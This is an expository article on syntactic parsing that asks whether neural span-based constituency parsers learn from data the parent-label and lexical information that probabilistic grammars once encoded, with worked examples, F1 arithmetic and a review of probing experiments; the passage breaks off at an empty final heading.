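# Do neural parsers re-learn what explicit grammars and lexicons once supplied?

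## What did explicit grammars and lexicons give a parser?

A syntactic parser is a program that takes a sentence and returns a tree showing which words belong together and what kind of phrase each group forms. For about two decades from the early 1990s, the standard parser of English contained a grammar, a set of rules for building phrases, and a lexicon, a list of words with their possible categories. Neural networks then replaced both, and parsers became more accurate. In *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?*, Gaddy, Stern and Klein (2018) asked whether these networks had learned from examples the same information that people once built into the grammar and the lexicon.

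### Trees and treebanks

Take the sentence "The flight includes a meal", an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Statistical Constituency Parsing*. The words "a meal" behave as a unit, and so do "The flight". Linguists call such a group a constituent. One piece of evidence, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, give, is that the whole group can stand in places, such as before a verb, where most of its words could not stand alone. A constituency tree shows all the constituents of a sentence, one inside another:

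```
              S
          /        \
    NP                  VP
   /   \             /     \
Det     N         V          NP
 |      |         |         /  \
 |      |         |       Det   N
 |      |         |        |    |
The   flight   includes    a   meal
```

Each constituent has a label, such as S for sentence, NP for noun phrase or VP for verb phrase. The categories of single words, here determiner (Det), noun (N) and verb (V), appear below these labels. The constituent directly above another is its parent. "The flight" and "a meal" are both NPs, but "The flight" has the parent label S because it is the subject, while "a meal" has the parent label VP because it is the object. A span is any stretch of consecutive words, even one that is not a constituent, such as "flight includes".

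A treebank is a collection of sentences with such trees. People usually make one by running a parser over the sentences and correcting its output by hand. The standard treebank for English is the Penn Treebank, particularly its *Wall Street Journal* articles. By convention, researchers train on sections 2 to 21 (roughly a million words), tune on section 22 and test on section 23.

A dependency tree has no phrases and instead links each word to one other word, its head. In the example, "includes" heads the sentence, "flight" and "meal" are its dependents and so each other's siblings, and the determiners depend on their nouns. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that a dependency parser links to the right head. The labeled attachment score (LAS) also requires the right type of link, such as subject or object. Constituency parsers are usually scored by F1, the harmonic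 mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Precision (P) is the share of constituents in the parser's output that also occur in the treebank's tree with the same start, end and label. Recall (R) is the share of the treebank's constituents that the parser found. If a parser returned the tree above without the NP over "a meal", all three of its constituents would be right, but it would have found only three of the treebank's four, so its precision would be 100, its recall 75 and its F1 about 86.

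### Rules with probabilities

Every branching in the tree corresponds to a production rule. S → NP VP means that a sentence may consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A grammar made of such rules is context-free: a rule for NP applies wherever an NP occurs, whatever surrounds it. A probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, adds to each rule the probability that a constituent with the label on the left consists of the sequence on the right. These are the rules for the example in a toy grammar by Jurafsky and Martin:

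| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → NP VP | 0.80 |
| NP → Det N | 0.30 |
| VP → V NP | 0.20 |
| Det → the | 0.40 |
| Det → a | 0.40 |
| N → flight | 0.02 |
| N → meal | 0.01 |
| V → includes | 0.05 |

The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, with each rule counted every time it occurs. For "The flight" that gives 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.0024, and for "a meal" 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.0012. The verb phrase comes to 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.0012 = 0.000012, and the whole tree to 0.80 × 0.0024 × 0.000012, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. Only comparisons between trees for the same sentence matter, so the tiny value is not a problem. "Book the dinner flight" has two trees, one for booking a flight that serves dinner and one for booking a flight on behalf of the dinner. Under a similar toy grammar, the sensible tree is several times more probable.

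Given a treebank, the estimated probability of a rule A → β is the number of times A expands to β divided by the total number of times A occurs.

The CKY algorithm (named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger) finds the most probable tree without listing every candidate. It fills in a table from short spans to long ones. For each span, it tries every split into two shorter spans and every rule that could join them, and keeps the best result for each label. Once it has covered the whole sentence, it traces the stored choices back down to recover the tree.

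### Why plain rules failed, and what parent labels added

A PCFG taken straight from a treebank parses badly, mainly because it treats every NP alike. Jurafsky and Martin cite figures from recorded telephone conversations in which 91% of subjects but only 34% of objects are pronouns. Klein and Manning, in *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing* (2003), found the same tendency in the Penn Treebank, where a subject NP is 8.7 times as likely as an object NP to be just a pronoun. A grammar with a single NP symbol has only one probability for NP → pronoun, which is too low for subjects and too high for objects.

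A simple repair is to add the parent's label to each phrase label before counting the rules. The subject of the example becomes NP^S and the object NP^VP. Because these are different symbols, each has its own rules and probabilities. After parsing, a program removes the additions. Eugene Charniak and Glenn Carroll described this parent annotation in 1994, and Johnson's *PCFG Models of Linguistic Tree Representations* (1998) explains in detail why it helps.

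His analysis concerns sentences like Groucho Marx's "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", in which the prepositional phrase (PP) may attach to the noun or to the verb. Suppose a treebank contains only these two kinds of verb phrase, with a share *q* attached to the noun. Noun attachment uses the rule NP → NP PP to form the object, so the rule's frequency among objects is *q*. But the plain grammar estimates the rule's probability from all NPs together, including the simple ones inside the PPs, which gives *q*/(2 + *q*). Multiplying the rule probabilities for each tree then gives noun attachment a relative probability of *q*²/(2 − *q*). In the *Wall Street Journal* trees *q* is about 0.48, for which the formula gives 0.15. The grammar therefore underestimates noun attachment by a factor of three, even though its probabilities come from counts of these same trees. With parent annotation, objects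 have their own symbol and the relative probability becomes *q*²/(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²), or 0.46.

Johnson then tested the method on the 1,578 sentences of section 22 with at most 40 words, giving the parser the correct word categories in place of the words. Parent annotation raised precision from 73.5% to 80.0% and recall from 69.7% to 79.2%, but enlarged the grammar from 14,962 rules to 22,773. The improvement closed about half the gap to the best parsers of the day, which also used the words themselves. Johnson thought it possible that prepositional phrases, the theoretical example, had little to do with the improvement. When he annotated only some labels, separating the S at the top of the tree from every other S was enough to gain about three points.

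Klein and Manning added such marks by hand and took the approach as far as they could. Their plain treebank grammar had an F1 of 72.6 on a development set of 393 sentences, and parent annotation of all phrases raised it to 76.8. They also made the rules more general. A treebank contains many long rules that occur only once, and new sentences need long rules that never occurred in it, so they broke each rule into steps that add one part of the phrase at a time and keep only a short record of the parts already added. With both changes, F1 was 77.8. They then kept splitting symbols wherever they noticed the grammar treating different things as the same.

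The most effective single mark was again a parent label, this time on the categories of words. For example, the most common adverbs are "also" and "now" directly under an adverb phrase, "n't" and "not" under a verb phrase, and "only" and "just" under a noun phrase. Parent labels let the grammar treat these three groups differently. Marking each verb phrase with the form of its main verb brought another large gain, 2.7 points, by preventing the grammar from allowing an infinitive where English requires a finite verb. The final grammar scored 87.0 on the development set. On the test set, it scored 86.3 for sentences of up to 40 words and 85.7 for sentences of up to 100.

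These results mattered because many researchers had believed that accurate parsing needed lexicalized grammars, in which each phrase label also carries the phrase's main word. Klein and Manning used no content words in their phrase labels, yet their parser beat the lexicalized parsers of 1995 and 1996. A 1999 parser by Michael Collins was still more than two points ahead, and they did not conclude that parsers should ignore words, which are needed to resolve some ambiguities. But a good part of what a grammar contributed was evidently information about a phrase's surroundings in the tree, most basically the label of its parent.

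Petrov, Barrett and colleagues (2006), in *Learning Accurate, Compact, and Interpretable Tree Annotation*, wrote a program that chooses the marks automatically. It splits every symbol of a bare grammar in two, re-estimates the rule probabilities to make the training trees as probable as possible, undoes the half of the splits that contribute least, and repeats. Six rounds turned 98 symbols into 1,043 and gave an F1 of 90.2 on test sentences of up to 40 words. The result became known as the Berkeley parser. Its symbols have numbers for names, but when Petrov and colleagues inspected them, they found much of what Klein and Manning had put in by hand, including the three sorts of adverb. The symbol for inverted sentences had split into one version that mostly appears at the top of the tree and one that appears inside other phrases. So training had recovered parent annotation well before neural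 parsers became common, though inside an explicit grammar whose symbols anyone could look up.

### What the lexicon held

The bottom rules of a tree, such as N → flight, belong to the lexicon. The Penn Treebank has 45 word categories, or tags, which are finer than the ones in the example. They include VBD for a past-tense verb, NNS for a plural noun and JJ for an adjective. For each tag, the lexicon gives the probability of each word, so "book" can be more probable under a verb tag than under a noun tag. Estimating these probabilities from counts in the training data works well for frequent words. But a word that never occurred in training has a count of zero under every tag, so the parser needs another way to choose its tag.

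Attia, Foster and colleagues (2010), in *Handling Unknown Words in Statistical Latent-Variable Parsing Models*, illustrate the problem of unknown words with the sentence "The shares recovered", where "recovered" is the new word. A crude solution replaces all rare words in the training data with a single symbol, UNKNOWN, and treats every new word as another instance of it. In their toy lexicon, that makes "recovered" an adjective, because rare words make up a larger share of the adjectives (4 of 24) than of the past-tense verbs (3 of 153). A better solution groups rare words by spelling. If those ending in *-ed* have their own symbol, only the past-tense rule matches "recovered".

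The Berkeley parser's lexicon sorted unknown English words in this way. As Attia and colleagues list them, the features were whether a word contains a digit or a hyphen, whether it starts with a capital, and whether it ends in *-s*, *-ed*, *-ing*, *-ion*, *-er*, *-est*, *-ly*, *-ity*, *-y* or *-al*. Combinations of such features gave about 50 classes of unknown word. Klein and Manning had blended the same sort of evidence with ordinary counts:

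P(tag | word) = [count(tag, word) + κ · P(tag | class)] / [count(word) + κ]

Here the class depends on a word's capitals, suffix, digits and other characters, and κ is a constant. Both counts are zero for a new word, so only the class matters, but the counts far outweigh the class when a word is common.

The benefit for English newspaper text was modest. The blending added half a point to the score of Klein and Manning's plain grammar. Spelling features improved Attia and colleagues' parser, which followed the Berkeley design, by 0.3 points in English, 1.6 in French and 1.9 in Arabic (with words seen at most once in training treated as unknown). Only 2.8% of the words in their English development data were absent from the training data, and English endings are less informative than Arabic word forms. On this evidence, parent labels helped an English parser far more than suffixes did.

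### From rules to the words around a span

Grammars had to carry so much context in their symbols because a PCFG scores one rule at a time. Whatever a symbol leaves out has no effect on the score. Hall, Durrett and Klein (2014), in *Less Grammar, More Features*, noticed that much of this context is also visible in the sentence itself, which a parser can consult directly. They kept a bare grammar with plain labels and let the score of each rule depend on the words at the place where the rule applies. In "no read messages in his inbox", for instance, "read" could be a verb or an adjective. The word "no" before it settles the matter, since verb phrases rarely follow "no". The F1 on development sentences of up to 40 words rose as they added features:

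| Information available to the score | F1 |
|---|---|
| The rule, with basic word features for the tags | 73.0 |
| Also the first and last word of the span, and its length | 85.0 |
| Also the words just before and just after the span | 89.0 |
| Also the words on either side of the split between its two parts | 89.7 |
| Also the pattern of capitals, digits and punctuation | 89.9 |

None of these features uses the parent label. Yet when Hall and colleagues added parent annotation, F1 rose only from 90.1 to 90.5, whereas the same step had raised F1 by about four points for Klein and Manning. Adding main words to the labels helped even less. The parser could apparently recover most of what the parent label had supplied from nearby words and the length of the phrase. On the full English test set, it scored 89.2, below the Berkeley parser's 90.1. Across nine other languages, it averaged 83.2 against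 the Berkeley parser's 78.5, in part because the Berkeley lexicon's treatment of unknown words suited English.

Hall and colleagues also considered a parser with no grammar, which would label each span independently as an NP, a VP or nothing. They thought this problematic because the labelled spans must nest to form a tree, and they kept their small grammar largely to ensure that they did. Neural span-based parsers came much closer to working without a grammar.

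### Encoders and probes

A different way of supplying context made that step possible. Instead of hand-picked features, a neural parser uses an encoder, a network that turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on both the word and the rest of the sentence. The word "read" starts with the same vector in every sentence, but the encoder's output for it differs between "no read messages" and "they read messages".

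In the parsers of the mid-2010s the encoder was usually an LSTM, short for long short-term memory. This network processes the words one by one and carries a memory vector *c* along the sentence. At each word it computes three gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current word's vector and its own previous output. The gates control what happens to the memory:

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ⊙ *g*ₜ  and  *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ ⊙ tanh(*c*ₜ)

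The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors element by element. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate *i* how much of the new material *g* is added, and the output gate *o* how much of the memory appears in the output *h*. Because a gate can stay near 1 for many steps, a word early in the sentence can still affect the output much later. Parsers generally run one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, so their combined outputs reflect the words on both sides. Later systems mostly use a transformer instead, an encoder that does the same job but computes each word's vector from all the others at once.

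Training adjusts the encoder's weights until the parser scores correct trees higher than wrong ones, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of the numbers. An LSTM outputs a few hundred decimal fractions, whereas one could inspect the Berkeley parser's grammar and find the symbol for a sentence-initial pronoun.

Researchers therefore examine such vectors with a probe. They freeze a trained parser so that its weights no longer change, run it over treebank sentences, and store the vectors. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a chosen property from each vector. In the simplest case, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. To test for parent labels, as Gaddy and colleagues did, researchers would give the classifier the vector for "a meal" and count VP as correct.

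Researchers score the classifier on sentences it was not trained on, because even a small classifier can memorize some of its training examples. They also compare the score with a baseline. If most phrases in a treebank had the same parent label, a classifier could do well by always guessing that label, without using the vector. A property is decodable from the vectors when a probe predicts it on unseen data clearly better than such guessing.

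## How can a parser without grammar rules produce trees?

Hall and colleagues still relied on a small grammar to make phrases nest, but Gaddy and colleagues built a parser with no production rules. A neural network scores every label for every span of the sentence, and a search algorithm finds the highest-scoring set of labelled spans that nest into a tree. *A Minimal Span-Based Neural Constituency Parser* (Stern, Andreas and Klein, 2017) introduced most of this design, which Gaddy and colleagues simplified in 2018.

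### From words to span vectors

Each word enters the network as two vectors joined end to end. One is specific to the word and consists of 100 numbers that training adjusts. Words that never occurred in the training data all share one vector for unknown words. To train this shared vector, the training program replaces known words with the unknown-word symbol with probability 1/(1 + frequency). A word that occurs once is replaced half the time, and a word that occurs 99 times is replaced one time in a hundred.

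The other vector comes from the word's spelling. A small LSTM runs over the characters in both directions, and its two final outputs form the vector. An unknown word such as "recovered" therefore has a vector that depends on its ending. Stern and colleagues supplied word categories from a separate tagging program instead of using a character LSTM.

A larger LSTM with two layers then runs over the whole sentence in both directions. Its outputs belong to the positions between words. In "She plays tennis", position 0 is before "She", position 1 is after it, and position 3 is the end of the sentence, so "plays tennis" is the span (1, 3). At each position *i* there is a forward output **f**ᵢ, which depends on all the words to the left, and a backward output **b**ᵢ, which depends on all the words to the right. The vector for the span from *i* to *j* is

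**r**ᵢⱼ = [**f**ⱼ − **f**ᵢ, **b**ᵢ − **b**ⱼ]

where the square brackets mean joining end to end. The first part is the change in the forward output between the start and the end of the span, and the second part is the matching change for the LSTM that runs backwards. If **f**₁ were (0.2, 0.5) and **f**₃ were (0.9, 0.4), the first part for "plays tennis" would be (0.7, −0.1).

The vector produced by the subtraction also depends on words outside the span, because how an LSTM's output changes over "plays tennis" depends on what was already in its memory. The phrase therefore has different vectors in "She plays tennis" and in "Nobody who plays tennis complained".

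A small network with one hidden layer turns the span vector into label scores:

*s*(*i*, *j*, ℓ) = [**W**₂ *g*(**W**₁**r**ᵢⱼ + **z**₁) + **z**₂]_ℓ

The matrices **W** and the vectors **z** hold learned weights, and *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. The result has one score for each label, and the subscript ℓ selects the score for label ℓ. The scores can be any real number and are not probabilities. The span vector is the scorer's only input, so the labels of neighbouring phrases cannot affect the scores.

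### From scores to a tree

The score of a tree is the sum of the scores of its labelled spans:

*s*(*T*) = Σ *s*(*i*, *j*, ℓ), over all (*i*, *j*, ℓ) in *T*

The possible labels are those that occur in the training trees, and a chain of labels covering the same words counts as a single label. In "She enjoys playing tennis", an example from Stern and colleagues, the words "playing tennis" form a VP, and the S directly above it covers the same two words, so the parser labels them S–VP. The list of these chains is the closest thing to production rules left in the parser, since it records that an S may consist of a VP alone. The parser cannot output a chain that never occurred in training. Stern and colleagues tried predicting the parts of a chain separately, which would allow new chains, but their scores fell slightly overall.

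The parser also has an empty label, written ∅, for spans that are not constituents. Its score is always zero, so the parser chooses another label only if that label's score is positive. The empty label lets an algorithm that always splits spans in two produce phrases with three or more parts. In the treebank, the NP "the old man" has three words directly below it. The algorithm must split it into "the" and "old man" or into "the old" and "man". Either way, the two-word span gets ∅, adds nothing to the total and disappears from the finished tree. In the 2017 parser, the empty label had a learned score, and each span had a second score for being a span at all. Two ways of splitting the same flat phrase could therefore get different totals.

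The search is a version of CKY without rules:

best(*i*, *i*+1) = max_ℓ *s*(*i*, *i*+1, ℓ)

best(*i*, *j*) = max_ℓ *s*(*i*, *j*, ℓ) + max_k [best(*i*, *k*) + best(*k*, *j*)]

The best score for a span is the score of its best label plus the best total for two shorter spans that make it up. The parser chooses the label and the split separately, so its running time for *n* words and *L* labels grows as *n*³ + *Ln*². Using a grammar would multiply the *n*³ term by the number of rules.

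The following chart uses invented scores and only three labels besides ∅:

| Span | S | NP | VP | ∅ | Best label | Best split | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She (0, 1) | −4 | 5 | −3 | 0 | NP | none | 5 |
| plays (1, 2) | −3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | ∅ | none | 0 |
| tennis (2, 3) | −4 | 3 | −2 | 0 | NP | none | 3 |
| She plays (0, 2) | 1 | −3 | −2 | 0 | S | 5 + 0 | 6 |
| plays tennis (1, 3) | −1 | −2 | 4 | 0 | VP | 0 + 3 | 7 |
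| She plays tennis (0, 3) | 6 | −3 | −1 | 0 | S | 5 + 7 | 18 |

"Plays" gets ∅ because V is a word category, not a phrase label. For the whole sentence, splitting after "She" gives 5 + 7 = 12 and splitting after "plays" gives 6 + 3 = 9, so the algorithm chooses the first split and adds 6 for the label S. Tracing the choices back gives an S made up of the NP "She" and the VP "plays tennis", with the NP "tennis" inside the VP. No rule excludes "She plays", which has a positive score as an S because it could be a sentence by itself. But it overlaps with "plays tennis", so a tree can contain only one of the two, and the VP leads to a higher total.

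Training compares whole trees. The program adds one point to a candidate tree's score for every span whose label differs from the treebank's, then searches for the tree with the highest total. If that is the correct tree, the weights stay the same. Otherwise, training adjusts them to reduce the gap between the two trees' totals. In the example, the tree with "She plays" as an S scores 15, or 16 with the added point, still below the correct tree's 18.

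This parser reached an F1 of 92.08 on the Penn Treebank's test section. On the development section, it averaged 92.22 over ten training runs.

### Labels that depend on each other

The span parser's search picks the best label for each span without looking at any other label, so it cannot favour a label because of the one above it, as a grammar can. Whether this does harm depends on output correlation, meaning dependence between two parts of the tree that remains once the sentence is known. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) distinguishes, for prediction tasks in general, between labels that depend on each other across all examples and labels that still do so once the input is known. Across a treebank, the labels of parents and children depend strongly on each other. But in "She plays tennis", the sentence alone makes it certain that "tennis" is an NP and that the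 phrase above it is a VP, so knowing one label adds no information about the other.

Suppose instead that a sentence leaves three analyses open:

| Probability | Child's label | Parent's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | X | P |
| 0.3 | Y | Q |
| 0.3 | Z | Q |

The child's most probable label is X, with probability 0.4. The parent's most probable label is Q, with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Choosing each label separately therefore puts X under Q, which doesn't occur in any of the analyses. A parser that scored child and parent together could return X under P, the most probable analysis.

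If one analysis has more than half the probability, choosing each label separately produces its tree, even when the sentence is ambiguous. For example, when an analysis has a probability of 0.51, each of its labels has at least 0.51, so any competing label has at most 0.49. An ambiguity with just two readings, such as the elephant in pajamas, is therefore harmless unless they are exactly tied. Apart from such ties, separate choices can go wrong only when there are at least three analyses and none has more than half the probability.

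Gaddy and colleagues argue that a model with access to the whole input does not need output correlations, since every part of the output is a function of the input. That holds when the sentence settles the tree, but not for every ambiguous sentence. Corro (2023), in *On the inconsistency of separable losses for structured prediction*, proved that training each decision separately can miss the most probable structure even with unlimited data. One of his examples is a dependency parser that faces a two-word sentence with three possible trees:

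- With probability 0.4, the first word heads the sentence and the second depends on it.
- With probability 0.3, both words attach directly to the root, an artificial starting point above the sentence.
- With probability 0.3, the second word heads the sentence and the first depends on it.

The root is the most probable head for each word considered separately, with a probability of 0.7 for the first word and 0.6 for the second. The parser therefore attaches both words to the root, which gives a possible tree but not the most probable one. A check for malformed output would not catch this error. Corro adds that separate training still performs well in practice, and considers the reason an open question.

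Part of an answer may be that such correlations are weak in ordinary text. Liang, Daumé and Klein (2008), in *Structure Compilation*, measured them for two simpler tasks, assigning word categories and finding names of people and organizations. They trained a model that scores neighbouring labels together, and computed how much knowing one label helps predict the next once the sentence is known. The average over the words was only 0.003 for word categories and 0.009 for names. When they chose each label separately, using the same model's probabilities, accuracy on word categories stayed at 95.0% and the score for names fell from 76.3% to 76.0%.

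Classifiers that labelled each word independently from simple features did considerably worse than the joint model at finding names. Liang and colleagues attributed most of this gap to the classifiers' use of a weighted sum of features, which could not capture how the surrounding words interact, whereas the joint model did so indirectly through the neighbouring labels. An LSTM can capture such interactions without neighbouring labels. Their theoretical analysis also suggested that independent classifiers need more training examples because they need more features. So explicit links between labels may still help a parser learn from a small treebank, even when a large one makes them unnecessary.

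### Removing the tree constraint

The span parser still has one output correlation, because its search allows only spans that nest. To find out how much this matters, Gaddy and colleagues trained a version without the search. Each span takes its highest-scoring label, or ∅ if every score is negative, which removes it from the output. Training also treats each span separately. Given the scores in the chart above, this version would return both "She plays" as an S and "plays tennis" as a VP. These spans overlap without nesting, so the output is not a tree.

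Without the constraint that its output must be a tree, the parser scored 92.20 F1 on the development section, against 92.22 with it, and 94.5% of its outputs were valid trees. An average *Wall Street Journal* sentence has about 25 words and therefore 325 spans, so hundreds of separate decisions were usually consistent with one another. Since no later step reconciles them, this consistency must come from the span vectors, which are all computed from the same LSTM outputs.

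Dependency parsers behave similarly. Zhang, Cheng and Lapata (2016), in *Dependency Parsing as Head Selection*, had an LSTM-based parser choose a head for each word independently. The outputs were trees for 95.1% of sentences in English and 96.7% in German, but only 87.7% in Czech and 87.0% in Chinese. They repaired the remaining outputs, along with trees whose links cross, using a standard algorithm that finds the best tree. This raised the unlabeled attachment score on English development data by 0.13 points. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that used hand-chosen features, the same repair raised the score by 0.62 points. The repair helped more when the encoder was weaker, as one would expect if a good encoder already learns much of the structure that the repair enforces.

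*Read, Tag, and Parse All at Once, or Fully-neural Dependency Parsing* (Chorowski, Zapotoczny and Rychlikowski, 2016) reports that only about 0.5% of the parser's outputs contained a cycle, in which words depend on each other in a circle. By the end of training, the network usually assigned nearly all the probability to one candidate for a word's head. That fits the idea that a sentence mostly determines its tree, though a network can also be confident about an ambiguous sentence.

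Gaddy and colleagues also cite *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (2014), in which Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues treated parsing as translation. They trained a network to write out the tree as a sequence of labels and brackets, without requiring the brackets to match. It produced malformed trees for only 25 of the 1,700 development sentences, about 1.5%. With a much larger training set, it produced 14, all for sentences or fragments without proper final punctuation, which were very rare in training. This is evidence that a network can learn what a tree looks like, but not that it can do without correlations between outputs, because the network receives the symbols it has already written as input and each decision can depend on earlier ones.

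Other experiments kept the constraint but made the parser's other decisions more local. Besides the chart search, Stern and colleagues tried a greedy method that starts with the whole sentence, picks the best label and split, and repeats this for each part. It commits to each split before examining the smaller spans inside it, yet in the basic version of the parser it scored 91.58 on the test section, against 91.69 for the chart search.

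In *Two Local Models for Neural Constituent Parsing*, Teng and Zhang (2018) compared two ways of dividing parsing into small decisions. Their span model separately estimates the probability that each span is a constituent. Their rule model estimates where each span should split in two, so it resembles a grammar whose rules have no labels. For both models, CKY assembles the best unlabelled tree, and another network then adds labels from the words upwards, so each label can depend on the structure below it.

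The rule model had a test F1 of 92.3. The basic span model scored 92.1, or 92.4 when it also learned to distinguish types of constituent. On Chinese, the rule model and the better span model both scored 87.3. Scoring how a phrase divides into its parts thus gave no advantage over scoring spans one at a time. When Teng and Zhang supplied the correct unlabelled trees, F1 rose to about 97, so most errors came from finding the constituents rather than labelling them.

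### What F1 leaves out

F1 counts matching constituents and can be computed whether or not the parser's output forms a tree. If a parser returned the correct tree for "She plays tennis" plus the overlapping S over "She plays", four of its five constituents would be right and none would be missing, for an F1 of 89. In a sentence with 20 constituents, one extra constituent like this would leave F1 at 98. Yet a program that needs a tree, for example to find the subject of a verb, could not use either output without repairing it. In the experiment without the constraint, 5.5% of the outputs did not form trees, or about 94 of the 1,700 development sentences.

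A score that counts labels one by one can also favour an impossible combination. In the example with three analyses, X under P has both labels right with probability 0.4 and otherwise neither, so it averages 0.8 correct labels. X under Q averages 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, although it is never right as a whole. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) states the general rule that when each label counts separately, the probabilities of the individual labels are enough for the best prediction, even if the labels depend on each other. One generally needs to know how the labels combine if only a completely correct output counts.

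Goodman's *Parsing Algorithms and Metrics* (1996) had reported the same effect in parsing with grammars. In his example, a grammar generates four equally probable trees, each of which would get 1.75 constituents right on average. A fifth tree, which the grammar cannot generate, would get 2.0 right on average. Goodman devised an algorithm that finds the tree expected to have the most correct constituents, even if the grammar cannot generate it. Its recursion has the same form as the span parser's, but it uses probabilities from a grammar instead of scores from a network.

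The similar F1 scores of 92.20 and 92.22 are therefore weak evidence that output correlations are unimportant, since F1 would fall little even if they mattered. The 94.5% figure is better evidence, but it measures only whether spans nest, so an output with X under Q would count as a valid tree.

Exact match, the share of sentences whose whole tree is correct, is more sensitive. Gaddy and colleagues do not report it, but the dependency parsers give some idea of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' repair raised attachment score by 0.13 points and exact match by 1.23 points, from 51.24% to 52.47%. How much this matters depends on the use. In Goodman's example, a user asks a booking system, "Find me all flights on Tuesday". If the parser attaches "on Tuesday" to the verb, the system might wait until Tuesday to answer, even if the rest of the tree is correct. By contrast, someone who corrects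 machine translations by hand saves effort with every constituent the parser gets right.

The gap between the two measures widens when there is little training data. *Please Mind the Root* (2020) examined a parser whose search guaranteed a tree but did not enforce the rule that only one word may attach to the root. Across 63 treebanks, an average of 1.80% of its outputs broke this rule. The figure was 24% for Kurmanji, a Kurdish language with only 20 training sentences. In relative terms, enforcing the rule raised Kurmanji's attachment score by 0.41% and its exact match by 22%.

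## Can a phrase's parent label be predicted from the phrase's own vector?

A span parser labels each phrase without using the label above it, although parent labels had raised the F1 of grammar-based parsers by several points. Gaddy and colleagues suggested that the LSTM makes up for this missing information. Older parsers used local evidence to identify competing phrases and a grammar to determine which of them went together. An LSTM processes the whole sentence before the parser scores any span, so its vectors may already contain much of the information about which phrases go together. If they do, a probe should be able to predict the label of a phrase's parent from the phrase's own vector.

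### The experiment

Gaddy and colleagues froze every part of their trained parser that contributes to the span vectors: the word vectors, the character LSTM and the sentence LSTM. They then trained a new label scorer to predict the label of each constituent's parent instead of the constituent's own.

In "The flight includes a meal", the phrase "a meal" runs from position 3 to position 5, and its vector is

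**r**₃₅ = [**f**₅ − **f**₃, **b**₃ − **b**₅]

The parser's original scorer should give NP the highest score for this vector. The new scorer receives the same numbers, but the correct answer is now VP, the label of "includes a meal". The sentence supplies four examples of this kind:

| Constituent | Span | Own label | Correct answer for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight | (0, 2) | NP | S |
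| a meal | (3, 5) | NP | VP |
| includes a meal | (2, 5) | VP | S |
| The flight includes a meal | (0, 5) | S | ∅ |

They trained the scorer with a margin loss, which is zero only if the correct label beats every other label by a set amount. With a margin of one point, the loss for a single phrase is

max(0, max_{ℓ ≠ ℓ\*} [*s*(ℓ) + 1] − *s*(ℓ\*))

where ℓ\* is the correct label. Suppose the scorer gives "a meal" 1.5 points for VP, 1.2 for S and less for everything else. VP wins by only 0.3, so the loss is 0.7, and training changes the scorer's weights to widen the lead.

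After training on the usual sections of the Penn Treebank, the probe predicted 92.3% of parent labels correctly on the development section. A lookup table that lists the most frequent parent for each label got 43.3% right, which is the best possible score using the child's label alone. The table gives the same answer for "The flight" and "a meal" because both are NPs, but their parents have different labels, so it gets at least one wrong. The probe made about 86% fewer errors than the table.

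The 92.3% accuracy is close to the parser's own F1 of 92.2 only by coincidence, because F1 also depends on finding the constituents. Whole sentences are easy cases because they have no parent, but they hardly affect the result. If each sentence had 20 constituents, leaving out the whole sentences would lower the accuracy only to about 91.9%.

### From decodable to redundant

In a short summary of the work, Gaddy and colleagues conclude that neighbouring labels in the tree are "redundant with LSTM features", and that grammar rules therefore need not supply them. Written out, the argument has these steps:

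1. Production rules gave older parsers information about which labels occur above which others.
2. The vector of a phrase predicts the label of its parent.
3. So the vector lacks little of the information that the rules gave about parents and children.
4. So the parser does not need rules to supply it.

The opening premise is true but describes only part of what grammars did. *Robust Probabilistic Predictive Syntactic Processing* describes a parser whose rule probabilities depend on parent and sibling labels. Conditioning on these labels proved very useful. For example, a VP directly under another VP, as after an auxiliary verb, tends to have different parts from a VP directly under S.

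The experiment establishes the second premise for English newspaper text. The inference from that premise to "little is missing" is less secure, because 92.3% is an average over all constituents. Many parent labels are obvious, such as PP for a noun phrase that follows a preposition, but others are hard, such as the parent of "in my pajamas" in Groucho Marx's sentence, which may be a VP or an NP. Grammar-based parsers needed help mostly with the hard cases, and a probe could miss many of these and still reach a high average.

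A related experiment shows that a grammar and a network can succeed on different sentences. Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, trained LSTMs to translate English, then used probes to predict the labels of the phrases above each word. They compared these with LSTMs trained directly to predict the labels and with Klein and Manning's grammar-based parser. For labels high above the word, accuracies on individual sentences had a correlation of 0.84 between the two kinds of LSTM, but only 0.61 between the translation LSTMs and the grammar-based parser.

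The grammar was less accurate overall than the translation LSTMs, but it did 9% better on the 50 sentences where they did worst. Sixteen of these sentences either left out a form of "to be" that would have marked the structure, as in "He pronounced the homework finished", or placed two descriptions of the same thing side by side. None of the 50 easiest sentences did either. Chang and Rafferty's LSTMs were at a disadvantage because they ran only from left to right and had no access to later words, unlike a parser's two-way LSTM. Even so, a similar average score does not guarantee that a network has learned what a grammar contains.

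The last step, from "little is missing" to "not needed", has a sound basis in information theory. Once the parser has a phrase's vector, the information that the parent label can add about the phrase's own label is at most the uncertainty that the vector leaves about the parent. If the vector determined the parent completely, a rule connecting the two labels would add no information. At 92.3% accuracy some uncertainty remains, and the experiment does not show how much of it would matter for the parser's decisions. The reasoning also concerns only what a scorer could extract from the vector in principle, and a rule could still help a scorer that fails to extract it.

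### A fairer comparison

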